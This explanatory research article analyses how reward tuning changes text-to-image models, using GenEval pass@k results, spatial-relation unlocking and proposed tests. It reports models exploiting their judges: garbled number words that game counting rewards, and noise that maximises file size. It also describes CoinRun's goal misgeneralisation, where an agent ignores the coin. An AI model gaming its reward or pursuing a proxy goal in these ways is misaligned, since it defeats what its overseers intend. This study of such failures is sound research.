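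In a smaller experiment, Zhang and Liu trained their own adapter on all the skills except single objects, using only 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes. The training set had 23,308 distinct prompts, but the run produced only about 14,000 pictures, eight for each prompt drawn, so most of the prompts were never used. The success rate still rose from 0.51 to 0.56 on 322 official prompts absent from the training set, and from 0.46 to 0.53 on 256 prompts about the 20 excluded classes.

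Between 97 and 98 percent of this gain was on prompts that the base model had solved at least once in 32 attempts. But such prompts made up 91 percent of one test set and 93 percent of the other, so a gain spread evenly over all prompts would have looked much the same. Every skill also had a $k^*$ of 2, but so would any gain this small. On prompts that the base model had never solved, the new adapter succeeded only about 2 percent of the time, which is better evidence. At least early in training, the model improved on unfamiliar objects but still rarely solved prompts it had never solved before. This was a single training run, and another might go differently.

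Sharpening can spread to new prompts because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose the correct pictures for many training prompts show well-separated objects on a plain background, while the failures are cluttered. Updates that favour the clear layout for "a bench and a bear" will probably also favour it for "a toaster and a clock". If the base model already drew the toaster and clock clearly on a few seeds, it will now do so on more. Zhang and Liu add that the network's velocity changes smoothly from one seed to the next, so strengthening the path to a good picture also pulls nearby seeds toward it.

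This account doesn't explain why good pictures become more common for unseen prompts. Nobody scored the model's pictures for the toaster and the clock during tuning, so something in the network must make the good ones more likely. It might be a default layout, a general tendency not to add extra objects, or even an internal estimate of the score. Sharpening describes which pictures become more common, and the mechanism in any of the other three explanations could cause it. A high rate of recovery by selection therefore doesn't rule out a learned objective, although it does make one less necessary for these skills.

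### Less variety among correct pictures

Zhang and Liu measured how varied the pictures for each prompt were with DINOv2, a network that turns a picture into a list of features. They generated eight pictures per prompt and averaged the distances between their features. Over 200 prompts, the average fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after tuning. It would have been close to zero if the model had simply repeated a stored picture for each prompt, so the seed still changed the tuned model's pictures considerably.

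Removing failures should reduce variety somewhat, because pictures can fail in many ways. To check how much this mattered, Zhang and Liu compared only correct pictures, on the 127 prompts for which both models had at least three. Average variety still fell from 0.34 to 0.24.

In the simplest form of sharpening, all correct pictures earn the same reward, so the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Correct pictures would become more frequent overall but stay as varied as before. Because variety fell, the tuned model must also have come to favour some correct pictures over others.

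Suppose, for example, that the base model draws "a bench and a bear" in a busy park half the time and on a plain background the other half. It gets 20 percent of the park pictures right and 80 percent of the plain ones, so one in five of its correct pictures shows a park. If tuning makes the model use the plain background 90 percent of the time, its success rate rises from 50 to 74 percent, but only about one in 37 correct pictures shows a park. The model has become more accurate and less varied by changing its default layout, which is close to what the style-shift view proposes. The aimless drift that McAllister and colleagues saw in Flow-GRPO's pictures could also have reduced variety.

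Pass@k counts only correct pictures and doesn't compare what they look like. To test more directly whether the model repeats its own pictures, an experimenter could generate several hundred pictures for each prompt with the base model, keep the correct ones, and find the closest match to each of the tuned model's pictures. If the tuned model's pictures were about as close to the base model's correct pictures as those are to one another, the model would be repeating itself fairly literally. If they were much further away, it would be solving the same prompts with new pictures.

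### How far the evidence goes

Zhang and Liu's preprint covers one base model and one tuning algorithm. The detector that supplied the reward also judged every test picture, and no people rated the results. However, using 40 denoising steps instead of 25, or generating larger pictures, changed the overall success rates they checked by at most 0.02. The same four skills still count as sharpened under the official scoring rule, with $k^*$ between 5 and 14.

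They disclose that an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote the experiment code, ran the experiments, produced the tables and drafted the text under their direction. They say they reviewed and edited the text, and that they and a separate session of the agent checked the draft against the raw results. The official rule closely reproduces the published scores, which suggests that the code works. An independent replication would still be useful, especially for the pass@k figures, which have no published counterpart.

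Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models. As Zhang and Liu summarise it, Yue and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to argue that reinforcement learning narrows a model's reasoning to paths the base model already had, while *ProRL* (2025) reported the opposite after longer training. Zhang and Liu suggest that both may be right about different skills, and that a single benchmark-wide score hides this. On GenEval, for example, the overall $k^*$ is 31, but five of the six skills have a $k^*$ between 4 and 10, and the sixth needs more than 128 base pictures.

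The view is less convincing for DDPO's aesthetic tuning. The average tuned wolf scored about three standard deviations above the average base wolf. If the base model's scores follow a bell curve, the best of about 500 base pictures would, on average, match that score. Reinforcement learning can reach such rare pictures gradually, because each round trains on pictures from an already improved model. But if the base model draws such pictures this rarely, saying that it could already draw them tells us little. A new default style that raises every wolf's score is a simpler explanation.

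## The view that training repairs a skill many prompts share

Stable Diffusion never drew "a dolphin riding a bike" successfully before tuning, so its later improvement on that prompt is hard to explain if tuning only makes a model's good pictures more common. Black and colleagues argue that the improvement came from practice on other prompts. If so, the model may have failed with dolphins, sharks and snakes for much the same reason, such as a tendency to draw the animal beside the bicycle. Tuning on its occasional successes with a dog or a monkey could then correct this fault in the weights that all the prompts share, which would improve the pictures of dolphins too.

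This explanation doesn't require the network to represent the reward, or every picture to take on the same look. It also allows tuning to solve prompts that the base model almost never drew correctly. Zhang and Liu call this kind of gain unlocking. They call a prompt zero-coverage if the base model drew no correct picture for it in 32 attempts. They count a whole skill as unlocked if one attempt by the tuned model is more likely to produce a correct picture than 32 attempts by the base model.

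### How success on one prompt can help another

A prompt that the model almost never gets right can't teach it much on its own. If each picture is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ pictures contains no correct one with probability $(1-p)^G$. For $p=0.05$ and $G=24$ this is

$$0.95^{24}\approx 0.29,$$

so about 29 percent of groups contain no success and, with an all-or-nothing reward, teach the model nothing. If $p$ is zero, that is true of every group. Language models have the same problem. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that their hard prompts often make no progress for many training steps and then go abruptly from unsolved to solved.

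The help may come from other prompts. Let $J_c(\theta)$ be the model's average score on prompt $c$. A small training step on $c$ changes the weights by $\eta\nabla J_c$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, the score on another prompt $c'$ becomes

$$J_{c'}(\theta+\eta\nabla J_c)\approx J_{c'}(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla J_{c'}\cdot\nabla J_c .$$

The inner product $\nabla J_{c'}\cdot\nabla J_c$ is positive if the weight change that helps with $c$ also helps with $c'$. Suppose the relation words have little effect on the base model's layouts for "a bench left of a bear" and "a dog right of a tie". A change that gives those words more influence should help with both prompts, so the two gradients should point in similar directions.

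As it stands, the argument fails in the case where it is most needed. If every picture for $c'$ earns the same score, $\nabla J_{c'}$ is zero, and so is the inner product. Zhang and Liu avoid this problem by considering a single denoising path $\tau'$ that would lead to a correct picture for $c'$. The step on $c$ changes the logarithm of its probability by about

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau'\mid c')\cdot\nabla_\theta J_c ,$$

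where $\pi_\theta(\tau'\mid c')$ is the probability density of the path. During training, the sampler adds Gaussian noise at each step, so a correct path may be extremely unlikely but is never strictly impossible. Each update on $c$ multiplies its small probability by some factor, and the factors compound. If every update made correct pictures for $c'$ 1 percent more likely, 500 updates would raise their probability from 0.001 to about 0.14. By then, nearly every group of 24 pictures for $c'$ would contain a success.

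The inner product can also be negative. *Ray Interference* (2019) studies how conflicting feedback to shared parameters can stall reinforcement learning, so training on one prompt may slow learning on another. Zhang and Liu therefore expect unlocking only when many prompts fail for the same reason, the model already succeeds on some of them, and those prompts make up enough of the training for their common direction to dominate the updates.

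In experiments with language models, adding easier problems to training has sometimes helped with harder ones and sometimes not. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model on a graph-search task that it never solved at first. Several more elaborate training methods didn't help, but adding easier examples eventually let the model solve the task. In *POPE* (2026), however, adding problems that the base model solved about 30 percent of the time didn't help with the hard ones, and adding problems that it solved about 60 percent of the time left it solving even fewer of them. A likely reason is that easy and hard versions of one search task have more in common than reasoning problems chosen only by difficulty.

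### Spatial relations

GenEval's spatial-relation prompts are the best example of unlocking in image generators. They made up 41 percent of the training samples for the public Flow-GRPO adapter, and the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, already got some of them right. On 100 relation prompts outside the training set, Zhang and Liu found that tuning raised pass@1 from 0.16 to 0.94 and pass@32 from 0.69 to 1.00.

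Generating more pictures with the base model is a poor substitute for reward tuning. The base model's pass@128 is 0.89, still below the tuned model's success rate with a single picture. Choosing the best of eight base pictures recovers 41 percent of tuning's gain on relations, compared with 90 percent on the other skills.

Thirty-one of the 100 prompts were zero-coverage, and the tuned model solved all of them, with an average success rate of 93 percent. Zhang and Liu then drew 128 pictures from the base model for each of these prompts. Eleven prompts still had no correct picture, yet the tuned model succeeded on those 92 percent of the time. One of them was "a frisbee right of a motorcycle", which the tuned model drew correctly on all 32 seeds.

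On the other skills, the tuned model did best on prompts that the base model had already handled well. That pattern is absent here.

| Correct base pictures out of 32 | Number of relation prompts | Tuned model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 0.93 |
| 1–2 | 21 | 0.91 |
| 3–8 | 23 | 0.97 |
| 9–16 | 18 | 0.95 |
| 17–32 | 7 | 1.00 |

Zhang and Liu give this result more weight than any other. If tuning had only made existing successes more common, prompts that started with many successes should have finished well ahead of those that started with none. However, all the rates are above 0.9, so a ceiling effect may hide some of the difference.

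The base model's failures also suggest a common cause. It could often draw both objects, but it strongly tended to arrange them in some other way. For "a dog right of a tie", the detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures but never in the requested arrangement, because the model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. For "a book above a laptop", it drew a book lying on the laptop, often hiding it. Across the 31 zero-coverage prompts, 1,114 of the base model's 3,968 pictures contained both objects, but only 5 percent of those had the right arrangement. On the other 69 relation prompts, the figure was 48 percent. After tuning, it was 98 percent even on the zero-coverage prompts.

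### Left, right and the plain background

The results for opposite relations help to separate a repaired skill from a new default layout.

| Relation | Base model: both objects present | Base model: arrangement right when both are present | Base model: correct | Tuned model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Right of | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Above | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
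| Below | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.93 |

A model that ignored the relation word could do well on "left of" only by failing on "right of", so its average over the two could not exceed 0.5. The tuned model's average is 0.95, so a change in look or layout that is the same for every prompt cannot explain the result. The two sets of prompts name different pairs of objects, so a preferred side for each object could help, but there is no reason for such preferences to match the requests so well.

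A fixed change inside the network could still produce this result by strengthening the effect of the relation word. That would count as a repaired skill, because how each picture changed would depend on what its prompt asks for.

The default layout also changed. Zhang and Liu report that the tuned model draws the two objects apart on a plain background, with nearly the same composition for every seed. Their measure of variety fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on relation prompts, the largest drop for any skill.

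This layout probably accounts for much of the gain. The share of pictures with exactly one of each object rose from 0.40 to 0.96. Among those pictures, the share with the right arrangement rose from 0.39 to 0.98. The product of the two shares, which is the overall success rate, rose from 0.16 to 0.94, and each share contributed a factor of about 2.5. Drawing the objects apart on an empty background could explain most of the first factor, since it makes both easy to detect.

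The new default could also explain part of the second factor. When both objects were present, the base model satisfied "left of" and "right of" only 21 percent of the time. Placing the objects side by side in random order would satisfy either request about half the time. But satisfying it nearly always requires the layout to depend on the relation word, so the new default can't be the whole explanation.

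### Practised and unfamiliar objects

If tuning had repaired a general response to words like "left of", the improvement should extend at once to objects that never appeared in training. Zhang and Liu tested this by training an adapter only on relation prompts about 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes. They used groups of eight pictures and 10,777 distinct prompts, each used about once. At five points in training, they tested the adapter on 147 relation prompts, some naming one or two objects from the other 20 classes.

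The table gives success rates on all the test prompts and on the zero-coverage ones alone.

| Training pictures | All prompts, both objects practised | All prompts, both objects new | Zero-coverage, both practised | Zero-coverage, one new | Zero-coverage, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
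| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

After 26,000 pictures, the gain was similar for practised and new objects, and only about as large as the base model would get from one or two extra attempts. Unlocking came later, mostly on prompts where the model had practised both objects. After 78,000 pictures, the model solved zero-coverage prompts 45 percent of the time if it had practised both objects, compared with 11 to 14 percent if one or both were new.

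The new objects don't seem much harder in themselves. The public adapter, trained on all 80 classes, solves the same two sets of zero-coverage prompts 94 and 84 percent of the time. A permutation test also makes it unlikely that the gap came from how the prompts happened to be grouped.

Training on the exact prompt made no measurable difference. Of the 59 test prompts with two practised objects, 50 had been in the training set and nine had not. After 78,000 pictures, the success rate was 0.53 for both groups. Each training prompt came up about once, so almost everything the model learned about a given prompt must have come from other prompts, which has to be true for the argument from shared weights to hold.

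These intermediate results also help address the worry about a ceiling. After 78,000 pictures, the practised-object prompts that the base model had solved at least once averaged about 0.55, up from 0.22, and the zero-coverage ones were close behind at 0.45. If tuning had multiplied the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt, even the zero-coverage prompt with the highest base rate, 0.055, would have reached only about 0.2. This rough calculation suggests that tuning replaced the base model's layout on the zero-coverage prompts, because a uniform increase in the odds would have left much of it in place.

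So the model learned something broader than a list of prompts but narrower than a rule for the words "left of". It did less well on prompts with even one unfamiliar object. This is also some evidence against a very general learned objective. An internal estimate of whether the layout matched the request should have worked for any objects the base model could draw, unless that estimate also depended on practice with each object. Still, the success rate on prompts with two new objects rose from 0.17 to 0.42, so a good part of the improvement carried over.

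The learning might have been tied to objects because of how generators process prompts. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in one of eight spatial relations. Some used T5, a pretrained text encoder that is also part of Stable Diffusion 3.5. T5 mixes information from the whole sentence into the code for each word, and the generators that used it got the relation mostly from the code for the second shape. Hiding the second shape's name from these generators cut relation accuracy by 50 percent, while hiding the relation word had little effect.

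Wang and colleagues could move a shape by changing only the part of the code for its name that carried the relation. When they gave each word a random code instead, the generator developed a separate component that took the relation directly from the relation word. Small changes to a prompt, such as adding "the", harmed this generator much less than the T5 one.

If Stable Diffusion gets the meaning of "right of" partly from its encoding of the word "tie", a correction learned from prompts about benches and bears may not fully carry over to prompts about ties. This is speculative, because Wang and colleagues didn't study reward tuning and their main experiments used only three shapes. They did find that in PixArt-Sigma, a larger pretrained generator, the encodings of both the relation word and the object words contain spatial information.

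Longer training might close the gap. In the original Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues also trained on 60 classes and tested on the other 20, and the position score rose from 0.26 to 0.84. Neither they nor Wan and colleagues, who found a similar gain with FUDOKI, reported separate results for prompts the base model had never solved, so the hardest prompts may still lag. Zhang and Liu's run made almost no progress between 78,000 and 95,000 pictures, and they don't know why.

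Counting also carries over only in part. Liu and colleagues trained a model to draw two, three or four objects, then tested it on five or six. Training raised its accuracy on these larger numbers from 0.13 to 0.48, but the model still failed about half the time.

### Faults that belong to one word

Training on other prompts should do little to fix a fault that few of them share. Two of the three colour prompts that the public adapter never solved show such faults. The adapter draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which GenEval's detector classes as a teddy bear, and it colours "a brown orange" orange. Zhang and Liu attribute such failures to how the base model interprets a particular word. Training the model to place a bench beside a bear does not push it to change that interpretation, and the KL penalty discourages any change.

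A version of the adapter trained without the penalty offers a partial test. It drew the purple bear correctly on all 32 seeds and the brown orange, as a dried slice, on 31. But it drew the third stubborn colour prompt, "a white kite", correctly on only three, and it made ten other prompts noticeably worse. The penalty therefore seems to have kept some interpretations from changing, though three prompts are weak evidence.

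Attribute binding, where each of two objects needs its own colour, is an intermediate case. Tuning produced at least one correct picture for nine of the ten zero-coverage prompts, but the average success rate across the ten was only 0.24. Under GenEval's official scoring rule, which usually accepts extra objects, only four of these prompts count as zero-coverage, and the skill counts as sharpened instead.

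### Lettering

Text rendering shows both kinds of gain. Zhang and Liu tested the public adapter trained with rewards from a text reader, using 200 new prompts that each asked for a quoted string. They counted a picture as correct only if the text reader found the whole string, ignoring capitalization and spaces.

| Length of the string | Base pass@1 | Base pass@32 | Tuned pass@1 | Tuned pass@32 | Zero-coverage strings solved |
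|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 characters | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 9 of 12 |
| 14 to 16 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 12 of 12 |
| 17 or more | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 16 of 18 |

The overall results look like sharpening. Pass@1 across all prompts rose from 0.19 to 0.64, and 84 percent of the gain was on strings that the base model had already rendered at least once. The tuned model also did best where the base model had done well, with a success rate of 0.93 on strings that the base model had rendered at least 17 times out of 32, compared with 0.35 on strings that the base model had never rendered.

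But the tuned model also correctly rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the base model never got right. For example, it drew "Unlock Secrets" correctly on 28 of 32 seeds. Pass@32 rose most for the longest strings, where the base model had the most room for improvement.

A general improvement in drawing letters could produce both patterns. Suppose the model gets each letter right independently with probability $q$, and so renders a 16-letter string correctly with probability $q^{16}$. At $q=0.80$, it would succeed less than 3 percent of the time, and 32 attempts would all fail about 40 percent of the time. At $q=0.97$, it would succeed 61 percent of the time. The string would appear to go from unsolved to mostly solved, although the model had only become more reliable at drawing letters it could usually draw before. Real spelling errors aren't independent, but the example shows that a prompt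 can have zero coverage even if the base model already has some of the skill it requires.

### Rare successes and missing measurements

The same doubt applies to spatial relations. If a prompt has no correct picture in 32 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9 percent. When Zhang and Liu drew 128 pictures per prompt from the base model, they found at least one success for 20 of the 31 zero-coverage relation prompts. For the other eleven, they can only say with 95 percent confidence that each success rate is below 2.3 percent. Training may therefore unlock a prompt by making very rare correct pictures more common, with other prompts supplying most of the training signal.

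The model may also learn more from training on a hard prompt than the argument about all-failure groups suggests. On relation prompts, a picture with both objects in the wrong arrangement earns a reward of 0.75, and one with an object missing or doubled earns 1/3. The model can therefore still learn from a group with no correct picture to draw both objects, though not where to put them.

Partial credit for drawing both objects can make correct arrangements more common by chance. The base model's success rate on the 31 prompts was about 1.4 percent, so only 29 percent of groups of 24 images would contain a success. If the model learned to draw both objects 95 percent of the time and still arranged them correctly in 5 percent of those images, its success rate would be nearly 5 percent, and 69 percent of groups would contain a success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses partial credit this way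 to start a language model on programming tasks it had never solved, and the model's success rate eventually jumps.

Partial credit is a bigger problem for the dolphin argument than for the relation results, because the relation test prompts were new. In the relation-only run, even the training prompts appeared only about once each, so any self-teaching on a prompt would have had to happen within a single group of eight pictures.

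The main gap in the evidence is that Zhang and Liu didn't measure the gradients. Their explanation is that prompts with the same fault have gradients that point in similar directions, but they tested only its consequences. A direct test would compute the gradients for many pairs of prompts early in training and check whether the inner products predict which zero-coverage prompts improve first. Given the results on practised objects, gradients should be more similar for prompts that share an object than for prompts that share only the relation word.

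It is also unclear why training unlocked relations but not other skills. Relations had a common fault, made up most of the distinct training prompts and left the most room for improvement, and the public adapters can't be used to separate these possible causes. The relation-only run, which gives the best evidence on how far the repair extends, had one training seed and between 13 and 17 zero-coverage prompts in each group. The permutation test accounts for the choice of prompts but not for chance differences between training runs, so a second run could show a wider or narrower gap between practised and new objects.

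## Tests on outputs that separate the reward from what usually goes with it

During tuning, high-scoring pictures regularly share features such as warm light or a plain background. A model that had learned to raise the score would therefore draw much the same pictures as one that had learned only to add those features. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to find prompts where one of these features no longer raises the score and check whether the model still adds it.

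### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test on an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles, but it earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

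This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skill in new circumstances but earns little reward, because its behaviour serves some other goal. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. In image generation, a garbled toaster is a failure of capability, while a flawless toaster in a style that the judge scores low is closer to what happened in CoinRun. Both lower the average score, so a drop in that score doesn't show which has occurred.

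Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

One explanation of a path is that it came from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, averaging over many possible rewards with prior weights $\eta$. The other is that a fixed rule $d$ produced it. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little reward but the first explanation still fits better. In a small grid world, the probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for both a path to the goal's old position and a path to its true position, but only 0.07 for a path that got stuck.

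This calculation uses only the path, not the network. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, so the CoinRun result supports only a claim about behaviour.

The researchers did examine one internal estimate of reward. Their training method gives the agent an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 game images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level and hardly changed when a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. So a system's internal estimate of reward can be wrong in new situations, and its behaviour may not follow that estimate.

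An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way reached the moved coin in 59.1 percent of levels. A baseline agent reached it in 55.5 percent, and the small difference may come only from learning to avoid monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. Tests on image generators need a similar baseline, such as a fixed change of style.

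When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much better at reaching coins wherever they were. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the training levels was enough to make an agent follow them anywhere. But in a maze where it had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on position until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. What a model follows therefore depends a good deal on how often training separated the reward from what usually goes with it.

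### Why exploiting a judge is weak evidence of an objective

Image generators often exploit weaknesses in their judges. Unlike the CoinRun agent's behaviour, which lost reward, these exploits raise the training reward. Training can therefore strengthen them directly, so Turner's objection applies.

The garbled number words in the DDPO experiments could have begun as stray lettering that the judge happened to reward. A uniform style shift doesn't explain them well, because the word had to match the number in the prompt. Tuning hadn't fixed the model's counting either, since the picture with the word resembling "six" contained eight turtles. The results fit a learned objective, but they also fit a habit of copying the number from the prompt into the picture.

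Black and colleagues report that the model rewarded for large files eventually produced only noise, with no recognisable content. This is an extreme style shift, since the reward was computed without the prompt and noise makes any image file larger. The result also counts against sharpening, because the base model would almost never produce pure noise.

In another run, they tuned one model on four prompts with the preference model ImageReward and also tracked the aesthetic predictor's score, which was not used in training. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score fell before ImageReward had scored 25,000 pictures. When the two measures diverged, the pictures improved on ImageReward, which supplied the reward. But this was a training prompt, so the updates had directly favoured such pictures, and the result is consistent with all four views.

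An exploit that training never rewarded would be better evidence. An experimenter could tune a model on counting prompts while discarding every picture that contains lettering, then check whether the tuned model writes more number words than the base model. An increase would suggest that the model had an internal estimate with the same weakness as the judge, since direct selection could hardly explain it. If there were no increase, the experimenter would learn little, because the estimate might lack that weakness.

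### The model tuned without a KL penalty

The Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained without a KL penalty is the best published example of gains and losses from the same tuning. Its overall success rate on the 553 GenEval prompts is 0.92, compared with 0.91 for the checkpoint trained with the penalty. But Zhang and Liu found that the two checkpoints' success rates differed by more than 0.1 on 117 prompts. The unpenalised checkpoint did better on 62 of these and worse on 55.

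| Prompt | Base model, correct out of 32 | Tuned with the penalty | Tuned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a black teddy bear | 31 | 32 | 24 |
| a white handbag and a purple bed | 0 | 6 | 27 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a blue handbag and a white cell phone | 17 | 29 | 9 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |

For the purple bear, the model now draws the animal instead of a purple toy, which shows it moving toward the judge's interpretation of the word. A new background couldn't cause that change, so this favours either a correction shared by many prompts or a learned objective.

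But the model also gave every picture the same pale background, and different seeds came to produce nearly identical compositions. This is a style shift, though the pale background may not have helped raise the score. For "a cow and a horse", the seeds converged on a composition that usually fails.

The tuned model did worse than the base model on ten prompts. This is evidence that it hadn't learned an accurate, general estimate of the detector's verdict, because a model with such an estimate should have avoided pictures that the detector rejects. One of the ten prompts was "a black teddy bear." Tuning may have made the model more inclined to draw real bears in general, which would have helped with the purple bear and hurt with the teddy bear. Zhang and Liu didn't test this, and one pair of prompts could easily be misleading.

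If the pale background were the main cause of the losses, prompts with white objects should have lost the most, since white objects are harder to pick out against it. The prompts that Zhang and Liu list individually don't show this pattern, since the white sandwich and the white cell phone got worse but the white handbag got much better. Scores for every prompt with a white object would give a fairer test.

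### Scores from judges that training did not use

A second judge can show whether a model has learned what one judge rewards or something that several judges score highly. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the usual 45 animals with the aesthetic predictor. They tracked other judges' scores on eight unseen animals, including a snail, a lobster and a jellyfish, as the aesthetic score rose. They compared DDPO with AlignProp, which differentiates through the judge, and with two versions of their own method, TDPO, which estimates a separate reward for each denoising step.

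On the unseen animals, too, the TDPO models got better scores from the other judges than DDPO and AlignProp models with the same aesthetic score. The researchers published these results only as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The differences suggest that each method also taught its model something that the aesthetic score didn't determine. If the models' objective were simply the aesthetic predictor's score, models that did equally well on it might be expected to do about equally well with the other judges.

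Zhang and colleagues compared pictures with aesthetic scores of about 7 from their own method, TDPO, and two rivals, AlignProp and DDPO. AlignProp's pictures had a fixed painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". TDPO's included both paintings and photographs, with backgrounds that suited the animals better. The researchers judged these differences by eye and had a stake in the comparison, but the grass behind the sharks is obvious.

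The grass supports the style-shift view, because DDPO's model seems to have given fish a background that suits most land animals. But it doesn't rule out a learned objective. The aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so it may reward grass behind a shark as much as grass behind a sheep. Shark and fish were also training prompts, so tuning could have rewarded the grass directly. Editing the grass out of the shark pictures and scoring them again could show whether the predictor rewards the grass.

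Agreement among several scoring models is also weaker evidence than it seems. The aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore all use CLIP-type networks to turn pictures into features, so they may make the same mistakes. All three scores could rise because of a shared bias even if the pictures are no better, so human ratings would be a useful check.

### Four ways to separate the views

The four tests in the table more deliberately separate the reward from the features that usually accompany it. They are proposals, though Zhang and Liu have already compared tuning with selecting among the base model's pictures, and others have tried fixed style changes as controls.

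| Test | Learned objective | Style shift | Sharpening | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen subjects for which the learned style lowers the score | The model drops the style | The model keeps the style and scores below the base model | The model uses only looks that the base model already gave the subject | No particular change of style |
| A reward for bright land animals and dark sea animals | Unseen land animals get brighter and unseen sea animals darker | Both kinds change in the same way | Each kind may move the right way, but only within the base model's range | Each kind moves the right way, perhaps beyond that range |
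| Controls with the same average score | The pictures differ from both controls | The pictures match a fixed change of style | The pictures match the best of several base pictures | The pictures differ from both controls on prompts that share the old fault |
| Half-finished pictures heading for a low score | The model improves them even if the fault is new | The model adds its usual look and leaves the fault | The model recovers more often where the base model sometimes does | The model corrects faults like those it practised on |

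A model may combine several of these changes, so the results could be mixed. The predictions are also for fairly pure versions of each view. For example, a learned objective that worked only for animals might fail every test that uses appliances.

### Subjects for which the style lowers the score

The first test is the closest to moving the coin. It puts numbers on the earlier example in which warm light helps with animals but lowers the score of a steel toaster. The experimenter applies the tuned model's warm tint to the base model's pictures of many other subjects and measures its effect on the judge's score:

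$$h(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[r(S(x_0),c)-r(x_0,c)\big],$$

where $S(x_0)$ is the tinted picture. The useful subjects are those for which $h(c)$ is negative. The experimenter then measures the tuned model's actual gain $g(c)$, its average score on the prompt minus the base model's.

If tuning only shifted the style, $g(c)$ should be close to $h(c)$ for every subject, whereas if the model learned a good internal estimate of the score, $g(c)$ should stay at zero or above. Plotting $g$ against $h$ for a few dozen subjects would therefore be more informative than the average gain.

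The experimenter should choose the subjects with one set of seeds and test them with another. If the same pictures were used for both, the tint would seem to lower some subjects' scores only by chance, and their apparent recovery would look like evidence for a learned objective. The base model should also be able to draw each subject in a look that scores well. Otherwise, even a model with a perfect estimate of the reward might have no better option.

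How often $h(c)$ is negative also depends on the judge. The aesthetic predictor might reward the tint almost equally on every subject, so $h(c)$ would rarely be negative. A judge that checks the image against the prompt should give more negative cases. With a text reader, for instance, a style of thick, decorative brushstrokes might help with short words but make long ones illegible.

The CoinRun results suggest a follow-up in which the experimenter tunes a second model with 2 percent of the training prompts drawn from subjects that the tint harms, then tests both models on other such subjects. If the second model dropped the tint on these as well, the first model's failure would reflect its narrow training set more than a limit on what such models can learn.

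### Bright land animals and dark sea animals

In the second test, the reward depends on the prompt. Let $B$ be the average brightness of a picture, from 0 to 1. The judge scores the picture $B$ if the prompt names a land animal and $1-B$ if it names a sea animal. The experimenter tunes the model on some animals of each kind and tests it on others.

The training set needs equal numbers of both kinds. In DDPO's list of 45 animals, only the fish, shark, whale and dolphin clearly live in the sea. If the other 41 counted as land animals, making every picture brighter by 0.15 would raise the average reward by

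$$\frac{41-4}{45}\times 0.15\approx 0.12 ,$$

so a style shift could earn most of what it would earn if there were no sea animals at all. With equal numbers, the gains and losses cancel.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that half of the base model's pictures of land animals have a brightness of 0.40 and half 0.70, while for sea animals the values are 0.30 and 0.60. The same is true for unseen animals. After tuning, the averages for unseen animals might be as follows.

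| What tuning did | Land animals | Sea animals | Difference | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Made every picture brighter by 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Made the better kind of base picture appear 90% of the time | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Taught a general link between habitat and brightness | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

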